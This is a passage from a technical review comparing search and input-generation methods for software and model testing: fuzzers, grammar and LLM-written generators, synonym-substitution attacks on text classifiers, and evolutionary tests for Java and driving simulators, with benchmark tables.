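| Boundary pressure | the highest score of any wrong answer minus the score of the right one | 0.35 |
| Grounding uncertainty | how unsure the system is about the symbols | 0.20 |
| Representation drift | how far the system's internal state has moved from its state on the starting input | 0.20 |
| Constraint violation | how badly the symbols break the task's rules, as when a Sudoku row has two 5s | 0.15 |
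| Novelty | how far the internal state is from that of any input kept before | 0.10 |

The signals have different units, so the tool ranks the current candidates from 0 to 1 on each signal and takes the weighted average of the ranks. A candidate that ranks first on boundary pressure and last on every other signal scores 0.35.

Two other versions learn the weights. For each signal, the first measures how often a failing input has a higher value than a passing one. If this happens 90% of the time, it multiplies the signal's weight by 11, and if it happens half the time, it leaves the weight unchanged. It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The second adjusts the weights in every round. Both learn from earlier runs with randomly chosen beams, and those runs don't count toward the budget of 256 evaluations.

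The comparison that matters most is with a search that keeps eight random candidates each round and ignores the score. The table gives the percentage of evaluated inputs that failed:

| Task and system | Random beam | Fixed weights | Learned weights | Weights adjusted each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, ISED | 1.1 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 13.5 |
| Shapes, DOLPHIN | 2.1 | 14.3 | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| Sudoku, ISED | 6.6 | 14.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 |
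| Sudoku, DOLPHIN | 1.4 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Sudoku, NASR | 9.6 | 21.3 | 23.6 | 23.7 |
| Arithmetic, ISED | 0.6 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| Arithmetic, DOLPHIN | 2.6 | 18.1 | 24.7 | 23.1 |
| Arithmetic, NASR | 3.3 | 22.4 | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| Commands, NeSyCoCo | 1.1 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The average rises from 3.2% for the random beam to 13.9% with fixed weights and 16.2% with learned ones. Much of this gain comes from one signal, boundary pressure, which averages 15.1% alone and beats the fixed combination of all five signals in six of the nine cases. Boundary pressure is essentially the score that DeepHyperion used for handwritten digits, with the sign reversed. A tester who can see the system's scores for its possible answers could therefore get most of the benefit by subtracting one score from another.

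Wen and colleagues also ran the same beam search using the scores from five older tools for testing neural networks. These tools mostly reward unusual activity inside the network. The best of them, TensorFuzz, averaged 6.1%. In three of the nine cases, the random beam found more failures than any of the five.

To check for repetition, they grouped failures that had the same starting input, the same wrong answer and a similar internal state. The search with learned weights found 74,506 failures in 11,508 groups, compared with 27,940 in 6,210 groups for TensorFuzz. It found 2.7 times as many failures but only 1.9 times as many groups, so some of its lead was repetition. All the counts for the five older tools are multiples of ten, probably because they were rounded or because all ten runs gave identical results. If the runs were identical, the ten random seeds don't measure how much those results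 vary.

They give no group count for the random beam. Its failure rates imply about 14,500 failures, so it could have found more groups than the guided search if few of those failures were alike. That seems unlikely, because DeepHunter, another of the older tools, found about as many failures and they fell into 5,450 groups. Still, the study doesn't show how much the score improves breadth over random choice.

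The score is worth computing when a tester wants many failures. The random beam had no signals to compute, so it made its 256 evaluations in 71% of the time taken by the search with learned weights, but it found 20% as many failures per second. It needed 8% more queries to find its first failure and found it in 74% of the time, so a tester who needs only one failing version of each input would do as well with a random beam.

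The near-tie on first failures has two likely causes. All the searches begin by changing the same starting input, so the score can't help until the second round. The averaging also hides differences, because Wen and colleagues counted a search that found nothing as 256 queries. Suppose half the inputs never fail under either method, and the others take 20 queries with the score and 60 without it. The averages are then 138 and 158, a ratio of 1.14, although the score makes the search three times as fast on the inputs that fail.

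Every search in the study used a beam of width 8, including the random search and the searches that used the older tools' scores. The results therefore support using a good score within beam search. They don't show that a beam of 8 is better than greedy search, or that beam search is better than evolutionary search with the same score and operators.

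## The case for better input generators over better search rules

The searches described so far differ mainly in which inputs they keep, but a search can only keep what its operators propose. If a fuzzer flips bytes in the text of a C program, almost every mutant has a syntax error, and the compiler rejects it before the optimiser runs. Whichever of those mutants the fuzzer keeps, it does little to test the optimiser. The alternative is to improve `PROPOSE` so that most inputs pass the early checks. The Havoc result also supports this approach, since Wu and colleagues closed most of the gap between rival fuzzers by giving them all the same supply of random mutations.

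Version B of the toy program, where coverage offers no guidance, is an extreme example. Suppose a tester extracts 1,000 four-letter words from the program file, including `BUG!`, and writes a generator that picks one at random. The generator needs 1,000 runs on average to find the crash, compared with 4.3 billion for random bytes. But if `BUG!` is missing from the list, the generator will never find the crash.

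### Grammars and Csmith

A grammar is a set of rules for building valid text. Kirschner and Soremekun (2025), in *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation*, use a small program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and accepts only text such as `euclid(36,20)`. Its grammar is short:

```
start   = "euclid(" integer "," integer ")"
integer = digit | nonzero number
number  = digit | digit number
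digit   = "0" | nonzero
nonzero = "1" | "2" | ... | "9"
```

A grammar-based generator begins with `start` and replaces each name with one of its alternatives until only text is left, so every result is valid. If a generator picked characters at random from the 95 on a keyboard, only one string in 70 trillion would begin with `euclid(`.

A grammar doesn't specify how often to choose each alternative, and this can greatly affect how often the generated inputs cause a failure. This program divides by zero when the second number is 0 and the first is not. If the generator chooses evenly, an integer has a 1/2 chance of being a single digit, and that digit has a 1/2 chance of being 0, so about 19% of inputs (1/4 × 3/4) crash the program. Kirschner and Soremekun also learned the probabilities from sample inputs, which mostly contained longer numbers. An integer then had only a 4% chance of being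 a single digit, so fewer than 4% of inputs would crash the program.

FDLoop uses evolution to adjust the probabilities in its grammar. It generates inputs, changes a few characters, runs the target, and relearns the probabilities from whichever input did best on the tester's goal. In experiments on 20 Java programs that read JSON, CSS or JavaScript, FDLoop beat all five rival methods in 86% of settings. These results support combining a grammar with a search more than they support using either alone.

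A grammar of this kind can't express every rule of a programming language. For example, it can't require a program to declare a variable before using it. Csmith, which generates random C programs for testing compilers, has to follow many such rules because testers look for bugs by compiling the same program with several compilers and comparing the outputs. A difference reveals a bug only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning, and the standard leaves many operations undefined, such as reading a variable that has no value yet.

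This meant that Csmith took a lot of work to build. *ELFUZZ* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) puts its size at 80,000 lines of code. *FUNFUZZ* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) cites earlier research in which Csmith, once highly effective, struggled to find new defects in recent versions of the compilers GCC and Clang. This is to be expected of a fixed generator, because it keeps producing the same sorts of program after developers have fixed the bugs those programs expose.

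### Zest: mutating a generator's choices

Tools in the tradition of QuickCheck, a testing library from 2000, let the tester write a generator as an ordinary program. A simple XML generator uses a random-number source to choose how many children an element has, which letters go in its name, and so on. All its documents are well formed, but most still fail the target's later checks. *Semantic Fuzzing with Zest* (Padhye, Lemieux and colleagues, 2019) tried such a generator on Maven, a tool that builds Java projects, and found that only 0.09% of the generated documents were valid project files.

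Zest stores the random bytes that the generator used and mutates those instead of the document. Changing one byte changes one of the generator's choices:

```
original bytes                     <foo><bar>Hello</bar><baz /></foo>
new byte for the first letter      <Woo><bar>Hello</bar><baz /></Woo>
new byte for number of children    <foo><bar>Hello</bar></foo>
```

In the second line, both the opening and closing tags change because the generator writes them from the same name. If AFL changed the letter directly in the text, the tags would no longer match and the parser would reject the document. Like AFL, Zest keeps any byte sequence whose document reaches new code. It also keeps a sequence if its document is valid and reaches code that no earlier valid document reached, even if an invalid document had already reached it.

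Padhye and colleagues compared Zest with AFL and a Java version of QuickCheck on five Java programs, with 20 runs of three hours each. QuickCheck used the same generators as Zest but no feedback, so the effect of the generators can be separated from that of the feedback. The table covers the ten bugs the tools found in code that runs after parsing. The last column shows the share of runs in which the tool found each bug, averaged over the ten bugs.

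| Tool | Generator | Coverage guidance | Bugs found | Average share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | no | yes | 5 | 24% |
| QuickCheck | yes | no | 8 | 53% |
| Zest | yes | yes | 10 | 85% |

QuickCheck, which uses a generator without guidance, did better at finding bugs than AFL, which uses guidance without a generator. Zest adds guidance to the generator, and it improved on QuickCheck by about as much as QuickCheck improved on AFL. One bug in BCEL, a library for handling Java bytecode, turned up in 5% of QuickCheck's runs and 95% of Zest's. The results for coverage are less clear. AFL covered more of the later code than QuickCheck on three programs and less on two. Zest covered 1.03 to 2.81 times as many branches in that code as the better of the other two tools. Its largest lead was on Maven, where no tool found a bug in the later code.

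AFL also found ten bugs in the parsers. The other two tools could not find these bugs because all their inputs parse. AFL found 15 of the 20 bugs, and Zest found 10. A tester worried about hostile files would care about AFL's bugs at least as much as Zest's.

The generators took far less work to write than Csmith. Each was about 150 to 500 lines long, and one of the researchers wrote each in under two hours. The researchers also gave AFL a valid starting input and a list of keywords for each program.

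### Writing new programs or editing old ones

A tester who knows the format can also write a mutator that edits stored inputs while keeping them valid. In June 2026, a maintainer of Wasmtime, which compiles and runs programs in the low-level WebAssembly format, compared this approach with generation.

The experiment used three generators and one mutator. The first generator wrote random instructions, then repaired the program, for example by supplying a missing operand. The second built a valid program from start to finish, and the third built one backwards from its results. The mutator inserted, deleted or replaced one instruction in a stored program, then applied the same repairs as the first generator. All four could produce the same set of programs. Each began with an empty corpus and ran 20 times under LibFuzzer.

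| Mutator compared with | Extra coverage after 5 minutes | Extra coverage after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random instructions, then repair | 47% | 1% |
| Built forwards | 45% | 2% |
| Built backwards | 38% | 1% |

The generators also had coverage guidance, because they took their choices from bytes that LibFuzzer stored and mutated, much as in Zest. But one changed byte can alter how the generator uses all the bytes after it, so a small mutation may rewrite most of the program. The mutator changes one instruction and leaves nearly all of the program unchanged, which probably explains its early lead, although the experiment didn't test this.

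A 38% to 47% advantage is worth having in a five-minute check before merging new code, but the choice hardly matters in a day-long run. The evidence comes from a single target, and the programs had no branches or loops. None of the four methods found a bug, as expected in software that more complete fuzzers test continuously, so the methods can be compared only on coverage. The experimenter had written the library behind the mutator, but he also helped to maintain the one behind the generators.

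### ELFuzz: evolving the generator

Language models are trained on many programs and data files, so they can write plausible inputs without a handwritten grammar. ELFuzz uses one to write an input generator, beginning with a Python program that produces random text. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 200 altered versions by joining the start of one generator to the end of another, finishing one that has been cut short, or rewriting lines in the middle. ELFuzz runs 1,000 inputs from each version and keeps ten generators.

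ELFuzz chooses the ten generators that cover the most code together. Suppose generator P reaches 900 branches, Q reaches 850 of the same branches, and R reaches 200 others. If only two can be kept, a rule that ranks each generator separately keeps P and Q, which together reach 900 branches, while ELFuzz keeps P and R, which together reach 1,100.

When Chen and colleagues switched to ranking generators separately, coverage fell by between 6.6% and 62.5%, depending on the target. Removing any one of the language model's three kinds of edit lowered coverage by at most 26.2%. So even in a tool for making better generators, the rule for choosing which ones to keep had a large effect. The comparison is uneven, though, because two kinds of edit always remained and no version replaced the language model with random edits.

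Chen and colleagues compared ELFuzz with four other ways of generating inputs on seven targets. Each method produced inputs for ten minutes, and AFL++ then used them as starting inputs for 24 hours. On three targets, they reintroduced old bugs by undoing the fixes. In SQLite, AFL++ took 30 minutes to find three quarters of the bugs it eventually found with ELFuzz's inputs. It took 18 hours to find that many with the next best inputs, which came from a handwritten grammar.

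Those times exclude the 40.6 hours that ELFuzz took to create the SQLite generator on a powerful graphics processor. With those hours included, the handwritten grammar would have found the same number of bugs in less than half the time on first use. If the tester repeats the campaign, for example on new versions of SQLite, ELFuzz's total time becomes shorter than the grammar's on the third campaign. This comparison excludes the time that experts spent writing the grammar.

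The lead was also smaller for simple formats. On targets that read JSON or regular expressions, AFL++ eventually reached similar coverage with the other methods' inputs. In a separate 14-day test of cvc5, a program that solves logical formulas, ELFuzz's inputs exposed five new bugs, two of which the developers had already fixed in a later release.

### FunFuzz: evolving prompts and programs

FunFuzz tests compilers with C and C++ programs that a language model writes during the search. It keeps the programs in five separate populations, called islands. The first prompt for each island combines a summary of the documentation with a different topic, such as memory allocation or error handling. Later prompts include a program from the island's population and an instruction to write something new, alter the program or rephrase it. A program scores higher if it makes the compiler run more lines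 of code that the program's island hasn't reached before. Every three hours, the weaker islands lose their lowest-scoring programs and receive copies of good ones from the stronger islands.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues compared it with Fuzz4All, an earlier tool that also uses a language model, and Kitten, which has no model and mutates a curated collection of test programs. Here are the results for C, with average coverage over three 24-hour runs and the total number of distinct compiler failures:

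| Tool | Programs compiled for coverage | GCC lines covered | GCC failures | Clang failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzz4All | 238,222 | 292,872 | 5 | 14 |
| Kitten | 857,567 | 316,900 | 9 | 26 |
| FunFuzz | 252,283 | 329,905 | 14 | 24 |
| FunFuzz with Kitten's collection | 479,888 | 372,275 | 34 | 52 |

FunFuzz covered 4% more of GCC than Kitten with less than a third as many programs, but found slightly fewer failures in Clang. The gain from giving FunFuzz good starting programs was larger than either tool's lead over the other, though part of it came from compiling nearly twice as many programs. When the number of compiled programs was held at 238,222, the starting programs raised GCC coverage by 7%. By the time of publication, compiler developers had confirmed 80 of the 119 failures found across all versions of FunFuzz. Another nine were duplicates of known issues, and 30 were awaiting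 a response.

Two of the study's shorter experiments allow a rough comparison between a better search rule and better proposals. One chose parent programs by coverage instead of at random, and the other gave each island its own starting topic instead of a shared one. After three hours, the gains in coverage were:

| Change | GCC | G++ | Clang | Clang++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents chosen by coverage | 9.9% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
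| A different topic for each island | 11.1% | 7.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

G++ and Clang++ are the C++ versions of GCC and Clang. The topics helped more on GCC and G++, and the selection rule helped more on Clang and Clang++, so neither was clearly more useful overall.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that failed to compile, hoping that unusual errors would lead the search to new code. On GCC, this cut coverage by 31,902 lines, or 13%, probably because the search filled up with broken programs, which never reach the optimiser. The same reward added 8,077 lines on G++, 33,455 on Clang and 34,368 on Clang++.

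The Clang gains are weak evidence that rewarding failure helps. The study tried seven changes to the scoring, and all of them raised Clang++ coverage by 27,000 to 35,000 lines, including some that made results worse on GCC. Because unrelated changes produced similar gains, the baseline they shared was probably unusually low.

### FUEL: steering a model toward rare ingredients

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *May the Feedback Be with You!*, test PyTorch and TensorFlow, the software in which researchers build neural networks. The test inputs are small networks written by a language model. Left to itself, the model tends to use common layers that developers have already tested well. Their tool, FUEL, therefore chooses up to three layers or other functions for each network and tells the model to use them. Each function has a value:

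```
V = 0.5/(0.5 + x) + 0.5/e^y + 0.5 − e^(−z/100)
```

Here x is how often FUEL has used the function, y is how many errors in the test itself have involved it, and z is how many new lines of code it has helped to reach. An unused function has a value of 1. After ten uses, a function that has helped to reach 200 new lines with no errors has a value of 0.91, while one with no new lines and two errors has a value of −0.38.

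FUEL uses simulated annealing to search for a set with a high average value. It proposes random sets and always accepts one that is at least as good as the current set. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts a set that is worse by an amount d with probability e^(−d/T), where the temperature T starts at 100 and gradually falls. At the start, it accepts a set that is worse by 1 about 99% of the time.

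The oracle compares two ways of running the same network, directly and through the framework's compiler. FUEL reports a potential bug if the numbers differ or only one of them crashes. These are the results of 24 hours on PyTorch for FUEL and two of its four rivals:

| Tool | Tests | Lines covered | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUEL | 3,587 | 97,195 | 8 |
| TitanFuzz | 40,721 | 98,487 | 0 |
| NeuRI | 632,310 | 92,274 | 2 |

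Like FUEL, TitanFuzz uses a language model, but it tests one function at a time. NeuRI combines functions at random without a language model. FUEL found eight bugs and NeuRI found two, though FUEL ran only 0.6% as many tests. These counts are small, but FUEL's wider record is good. Yang and colleagues reported 104 bugs to PyTorch and TensorFlow developers, who have confirmed 93 and fixed 53. TitanFuzz's result suggests that these bugs depend on combinations of functions, which a tool that tests functions one at a time can't produce, however much code it covers.

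### Agents that read the code

A language-model agent can also read the target's source code, look for a likely fault and write an input to trigger it. On version B of the toy, it would read the comparison with `BUG!` and need only one run. No search rule can improve on that, but the number of runs no longer measures the total work, because most of it is reading and reasoning about the code.

The crash oracle still works when the agent supplies an input, because a crash confirms the failure and the tester doesn't need to trust the agent's explanation. If the agent only describes a suspected fault, a developer has to investigate it. A fair comparison with a fuzzer would count the developer's time and the fees for running the model.

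### Cost, blind spots and baselines

Generating inputs with a language model takes a lot of time and hardware. FUEL produced one test every 24 seconds on a machine with four graphics processors. A fuzzer running at AFL++'s recommended minimum speed would make 12,000 executions in that time. The extra computation is reasonable for PyTorch, where most simple tests find nothing, but it would be hard to justify for a small image parser that random bytes can crash. ELFuzz doesn't need the model for each input, because its finished generator is an ordinary Python program.

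A model's generators may also lack the rare features that programmers avoid, which are often the least tested. Of 16 planted bugs that ELFuzz's inputs missed, six needed features that its generators never used, such as Python's `match` statement. Chen and colleagues add that the method may fail on binary formats and private software, which are scarce in training data.

Handwritten generators have gaps too. The one Padhye and colleagues wrote for JavaScript covered only part of the language. A developer who notices a gap in any generator, handwritten or not, can add the missing feature to its code. Testers can also pass the generated inputs to a byte-level fuzzer, as ELFuzz does, so that the search may reach files the generator would never produce.

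The published comparisons make it hard to tell how much the generator and the search rule each contribute. Most change both at once, although a fair test of a search rule has to hold the operators fixed. FunFuzz's study left out Csmith and other handwritten generators, relying on an earlier comparison between them and Fuzz4All. ELFuzz was not compared with a generator that a language model had written in a single request. It used CodeLlama, a small and now old model, and a stronger one might write in one attempt what took CodeLlama 50 rounds of evolution.

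## Which method finds failures with the fewest executions

No method needs the fewest executions on every target. In the experiments below, greedy search, a genetic algorithm and a search for a Pareto front each come first in at least one, and random generation sometimes does nearly as well. The ranking depends mainly on how long the inputs are, how many executions the tester can run and how rare the failures are. Many published comparisons can't show this because they change other parts of the search along with the method.

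### What a fair comparison keeps the same

A comparison of search methods is fair if they all use the same operators, validity check, oracle and budget, because any difference in the number of failures then comes from the search itself. If one method has a looser validity check, some of its extra failures may be inputs that the other method's check would reject.

*Searching for a Search Method* found that papers on attacking language classifiers often broke this condition. TextFooler's comparison with GeneticAttack, described earlier, is one example. In a more serious case, a 2019 paper claimed that a new sampling method beat GeneticAttack, although only GeneticAttack had to preserve the meaning of the text. Even GeneticAttack did not fully enforce this requirement, because its crossover step could change a text further without checking the result.

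Such comparisons are common, probably because researchers publish complete tools. A new search often comes with a new synonym list or meaning check, and running a rival tool as published is less work than rebuilding its search inside your own tool.

The source of synonyms and the checks used with it can easily matter more than the search method. On Yelp reviews, greedy search changed a BERT classifier's label for 39.5% of texts with one source and its checks, and for 93.2% with another source and its checks. In either setup, the success rates of the best and worst of ten search variants differed by less than 25 percentage points.

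Budgets are harder to equalise. Executions are a good unit for slow targets, where the search's own computation adds little to the total time. On a fast parser, a method that needs fewer executions can still take longer, as the earlier calculation for random generation showed. A fair count also includes the executions a method uses to learn or to tune its settings. Only some of the studies below count them.

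### Five search methods on text classifiers

The 2020 benchmark in *Searching for a Search Method* varied only the search method. It tested classifiers built on BERT and on an LSTM, an even older kind of neural network. Its success rates are therefore out of date, but the reasons some methods needed more queries than others still apply.

The benchmark used three search spaces, each with its own source of synonyms and its own checks on meaning and grammar. It ran every method in each space on BERT with three sets of texts and on the LSTM with two, which makes 15 cases. The score was one minus the classifier's confidence in the right label, and no search could change the same word twice. The five methods were:

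- Greedy search.
- Beam search, with widths of 4 and 8.
- Importance ranking, which changes the most important words first, choosing the best synonym for each. One way to measure a word's importance is to hide it and see how far the classifier's confidence falls.
- A genetic algorithm with a population of 60 and at most 20 generations.
- Particle swarm optimization, with the same limits. It combines each text in the population with the best earlier version of that text and with the best text found by any member.

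The table gives the results for BERT with synonyms from GloVe, a set of word vectors. Each cell shows the share of texts for which the search changed the label, followed by the average number of queries per success. The second row shows a variant of importance ranking that takes the words in random order.

| Search | Yelp reviews (long) | Film reviews (short) | Sentence pairs (short) |
|---|---|---|---|
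| Importance ranking | 33.2%, 187 | 17.8%, 28 | 19.3%, 22 |
| Random word order | 29.9%, 61 | 17.6%, 12 | 18.3%, 5 |
| Greedy | 39.5%, 810 | 20.6%, 35 | 19.8%, 7 |
| Beam, width 4 | 42.0%, 2,857 | 21.4%, 95 | 20.1%, 12 |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 21.8%, 175 | 20.1%, 18 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6%, 5,098 | 21.8%, 516 | 20.0%, 78 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 21.8%, 2,413 | 20.1%, 1,248 |

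On the Yelp reviews, particle swarm had the highest success rate but used 25 times as many queries as greedy search. The genetic algorithm had a lower success rate than greedy search and used more queries. Over all 15 cases, the genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than the beam of 8 only once, and it used more queries in 11. Particle swarm's success rate averaged 1.2% higher than the beam of 8's, but it used 6.3 times as many queries, even with one extreme case left out.

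The last few failures take many queries to find. For every 1,000 Yelp reviews, greedy search succeeds on 395 and uses about 320,000 queries. Beam search with a width of 8 succeeds on 427 and uses about 2.4 million. Each of the 32 extra failures therefore takes about 64,000 more queries, or a day and a half if the target takes two seconds per query.

These averages leave out the queries spent on texts where the search failed, and those searches were probably the longest. If an unsuccessful search took only as many queries as a successful one, importance ranking would use about 560 queries per failure found, greedy search 2,050 and particle swarm 43,000. Running a search that uses few queries on many texts therefore makes sense for a tester who has plenty of starting texts and doesn't mind which of them fail. Searches that use more queries make more sense when one particular text matters.

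### Why length and budget change the ranking

Let W be the number of words in a text and T the number of synonyms for each word. For the two population methods, p is the size of the population and g the number of generations. The number of queries then grows roughly in proportion to these products:

```
importance ranking     W × T
greedy search          W² × T
beam of width b        b × W² × T
genetic algorithm      g × p × T
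particle swarm         g × p × W × T
```

The number of executions greedy search needs grows with the square of the text's length. A text with twice as many words has twice as many possible changes to try in each round, and it usually needs about twice as many rounds before the label changes.

Suppose that each word has eight synonyms, and that greedy search needs one change for a text of 20 words and ten changes for a text of 200. Importance ranking chooses its words less carefully, so suppose that it needs twice as many changes. (On the Yelp reviews it changed 6.5% of the words, compared with 3.4% for greedy search.)

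| Length of text | Greedy search | Importance ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 20 × 8 = 160 queries | 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 queries |
| 200 words | 15,640 queries | 200 + 20 × 8 = 360 queries |

Greedy search needs 98 times as many queries for the longer text as for the shorter one, while importance ranking needs only ten times as many. However, greedy search changed fewer words than importance ranking, and beam search changed the fewest. The benchmark found that texts with fewer changed words generally stayed closer to the original in meaning.

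The order can reverse on very short texts. For the sentence pairs, greedy search needed 7 queries per success and importance ranking needed 22, more than even the beam of 8. Importance ranking uses one query per word before it tries any change, while greedy search tries changes right away and has few to try if only a few words have acceptable synonyms.

The best method also depends on how many queries are allowed. On both sets of reviews, importance ranking led when the limit per text was low, and greedy and beam search overtook it as the limit rose. The two population methods trailed even with limits of up to 20,000 queries per Yelp review. Particle swarm uses more than that in an average successful attack, so its lead in the table appears only when queries are unlimited.

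The benchmark recommends importance ranking when texts are long or time is short, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise. Every method it tested used the score, including the random-order variant, which still picks the best synonym for each word. The benchmark therefore can't show how much any of these searches gains over choosing without the score.

### A search space small enough to test completely

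*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) included a random baseline. The researchers combined four kinds of damage to an input, such as noise, blur, brightness and coarse pixels for images. Each kind had six levels, including none, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. To know the right answer in advance, they tested every combination on each of four benchmarks, one for images, one for pairs of questions and two for writing code.

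For each evaluation, Arif and colleagues applied one combination to the whole test set, which was 10,000 images in the largest case. They measured how far the model's performance fell and how closely the damaged inputs resembled the originals. The useful combinations reduce performance a lot while barely changing the inputs, so they searched for the Pareto front of these two objectives. The front had between 12 and 30 members, depending on the benchmark and the measure of resemblance.

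Four searches then looked for these members without being given their locations. The first was the Pareto search using NSGA-II described earlier. The second was a greedy search that changed one level at a time and restarted from a random combination whenever it got stuck. The third was an ordinary genetic algorithm, and the fourth tried combinations in random order. The greedy search and the genetic algorithm scored each combination by the lower of its two objectives, so a combination had to do well on both.

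The measure is the area under a curve that shows what share of the front a search has found after each evaluation. A random order finds members of the front at a steady rate on average, which gives an area of about 0.5. An area of 0.7 means that the average member of the front was found 30% of the way through, after about 390 evaluations.

| Benchmark and measure of resemblance | Pareto search | Greedy | Genetic algorithm | Random order |
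|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, SSIM | **0.704** | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Images, KID | **0.686** | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| Question pairs, chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | **0.693** | 0.526 |
| Question pairs, BERT-F1 | 0.651 | **0.782** | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval code, chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | **0.753** | 0.502 |
| HumanEval code, BERT-F1 | 0.730 | **0.783** | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| MBPP code, chrF | **0.697** | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
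| MBPP code, BERT-F1 | 0.690 | **0.751** | 0.631 | 0.490 |

Pareto search and greedy search each came first three times, and the genetic algorithm twice. Averaged over the eight rows, Pareto search needed about 400 evaluations to reach a typical member of the front, greedy search 420, the genetic algorithm 440 and the random order 635. The three guided methods therefore needed about a third fewer evaluations than the random order, and differed much less from one another. Greedy search was the least dependable of the three. On images, it did much worse than Pareto search and once did worse than the random order.

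The similarity measure affected the ranking of methods as much as the target did. One measure, chrF, compares sequences of characters, while another, BERT-F1, uses a language model to compare meaning. Switching from one to the other changed which method won on all three text and code benchmarks, even though the model under test and the kinds of damage stayed the same.

Arif and colleagues suggest that Pareto search does best when the front is broad, because it is designed to keep a range of trade-offs. Its three wins are consistent with this, since they came on fronts with 27, 27 and 24 members. But greedy search won on the largest front, which had 30 members, so size alone doesn't predict the winner.

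The comparison also favours Pareto search. Arif and colleagues chose its population size and two other settings by trying 64 combinations on the same four benchmarks, in 5,120 runs. The evaluations in the table don't include these runs, and the settings might do less well on a new target. The genetic algorithm had to use the settings chosen for Pareto search. The models were also small, and old by 2026. The code-writing model solved only 23% of the HumanEval problems on undamaged inputs.

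Pareto search needed to evaluate between 36% and 89% of the 1,296 combinations, or roughly 460 to 1,160, to find the whole front. At the upper end, running every combination would take only about 140 more evaluations and would guarantee finding the whole front. The experiment measured how early each search found the best trade-offs, so it doesn't show how soon each one would have found its first failure.

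### Random and evolutionary tests for Java

The largest comparison of random and evolutionary search is *An empirical evaluation of evolutionary algorithms for unit test suite generation*, which covers tests for ordinary software. Campos, Ge and colleagues built 13 evolutionary algorithms and two random methods into EvoSuite, so all 15 used the same operators for changing tests. They tuned the settings on 34 Java classes and compared the methods on 308 others, which avoids the problem with TESTNAV's tuning. They gave each method one minute per class and repeated every run 30 times.

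Random testing generated one test at a time and kept it if it covered something new. Random search generated whole test suites and kept the best one so far. The table compares them with three of the evolutionary algorithms. The first two columns of results come from runs with branch coverage as the only goal, and the last two from runs with eight kinds of coverage as goals at once. The faults are artificial.

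| Method | Branches covered | Faults detected | All eight kinds of coverage | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 69% | 43% | 45% | 41% |
| Random search | 73% | 44% | 64% | 44% |
| Standard genetic algorithm | 79% | 46% | 76% | 46% |
| One parent, seven mutants | 81% | 46% | not used | not used |
| DynaMOSA | 82% | 47% | 86% | 51% |

DynaMOSA, EvoSuite's later default, came first both with branch coverage as the only aim and with eight aims. With branch coverage alone, it beat random testing by 13 percentage points in coverage but only 4 in faults detected. With eight aims, its lead in faults detected grew to 10 points. However, three of the nine algorithms that evolve whole test suites covered fewer branches than random search.

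The best of those nine on branch coverage kept one test suite, made seven mutated copies of it in each round and took the best copy as the next parent. It never used crossover. This is close to greedy search, except that it samples seven changes instead of trying every possible one.

In an earlier study, *Random or Genetic Algorithm Search for Object-Oriented Test Suite Generation?*, Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues had instead found that random search covered about as much code as a genetic algorithm, and sometimes more. Campos and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Their evolutionary algorithms used EvoSuite's archive of covered branches, described earlier. They also chose harder classes, because many of the classes in an older collection of open-source projects are trivially simple. Because both factors changed between the studies, the comparison can't show how much each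 contributed.

Neither kind of search worked well when EvoSuite could not generate the inputs a class needed. On 28 of the classes, no search method covered more than a quarter of the branches. One of these classes needed a valid MP3 file. Another ran its methods only when it received their exact names as text, and the tests covered 1% of its 786 branches.

### Random and evolutionary search in driving simulators

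Evolutionary search has a clearer advantage in simulated driving. Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, tested Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, on a single scene where a pedestrian crosses the road. Their search could change the pedestrian's path and speed, the weather, the time of day and the colours of the objects. The genetic algorithm could run 200 simulations, each taking about ten seconds.

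The score rewarded scenes in which the car stayed close to the pedestrian and travelled far, with a large bonus for a collision. The algorithm used only selection and mutation, because its designers thought crossover might break the order of the values that describe a scene. It caused twice as many collisions as random generation with the same budget. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since Ebadi and colleagues studied only one scene and don't report the number of repeats or a significance test.

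Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Dynasto*, though from a much simpler simulator. They tested two controllers for a car on a two-lane highway. Each test set the actions of one other car, which could change lanes, speed up or slow down. They counted a crash as a valid failure only if the other car had left the controller enough room to react. They gave each method 4,000 test executions and repeated every experiment at least ten times on each controller.

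A genetic algorithm that evolved a fixed list of actions for the other car found many more valid failures than random actions did, on both controllers. It also beat an older reinforcement-learning method, even though that method could react to the controller during the run. The older method rewarded every crash equally, so much of its search probably went toward crashes that weren't valid failures. When Humeniuk and colleagues rewarded a similar agent only for valid crashes, it found more valid failures than the genetic algorithm.

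Dynasto combines the two approaches. It uses 3,000 executions to train the agent and the other 1,000 to replay the agent's successful actions from different starting positions and speeds that a genetic algorithm chooses. It found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the agent alone, and this comparison is fair because the training executions count toward the budget.

Replacing the genetic algorithm in the second stage with random choice isolates the effect of the search rule. The genetic algorithm found 31% more failures than random choice on the second controller, and its advantage on the first was also statistically significant. But when Humeniuk and colleagues grouped similar crashes, the genetic algorithm did not find significantly more groups than random choice.

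### Why the results differ between targets

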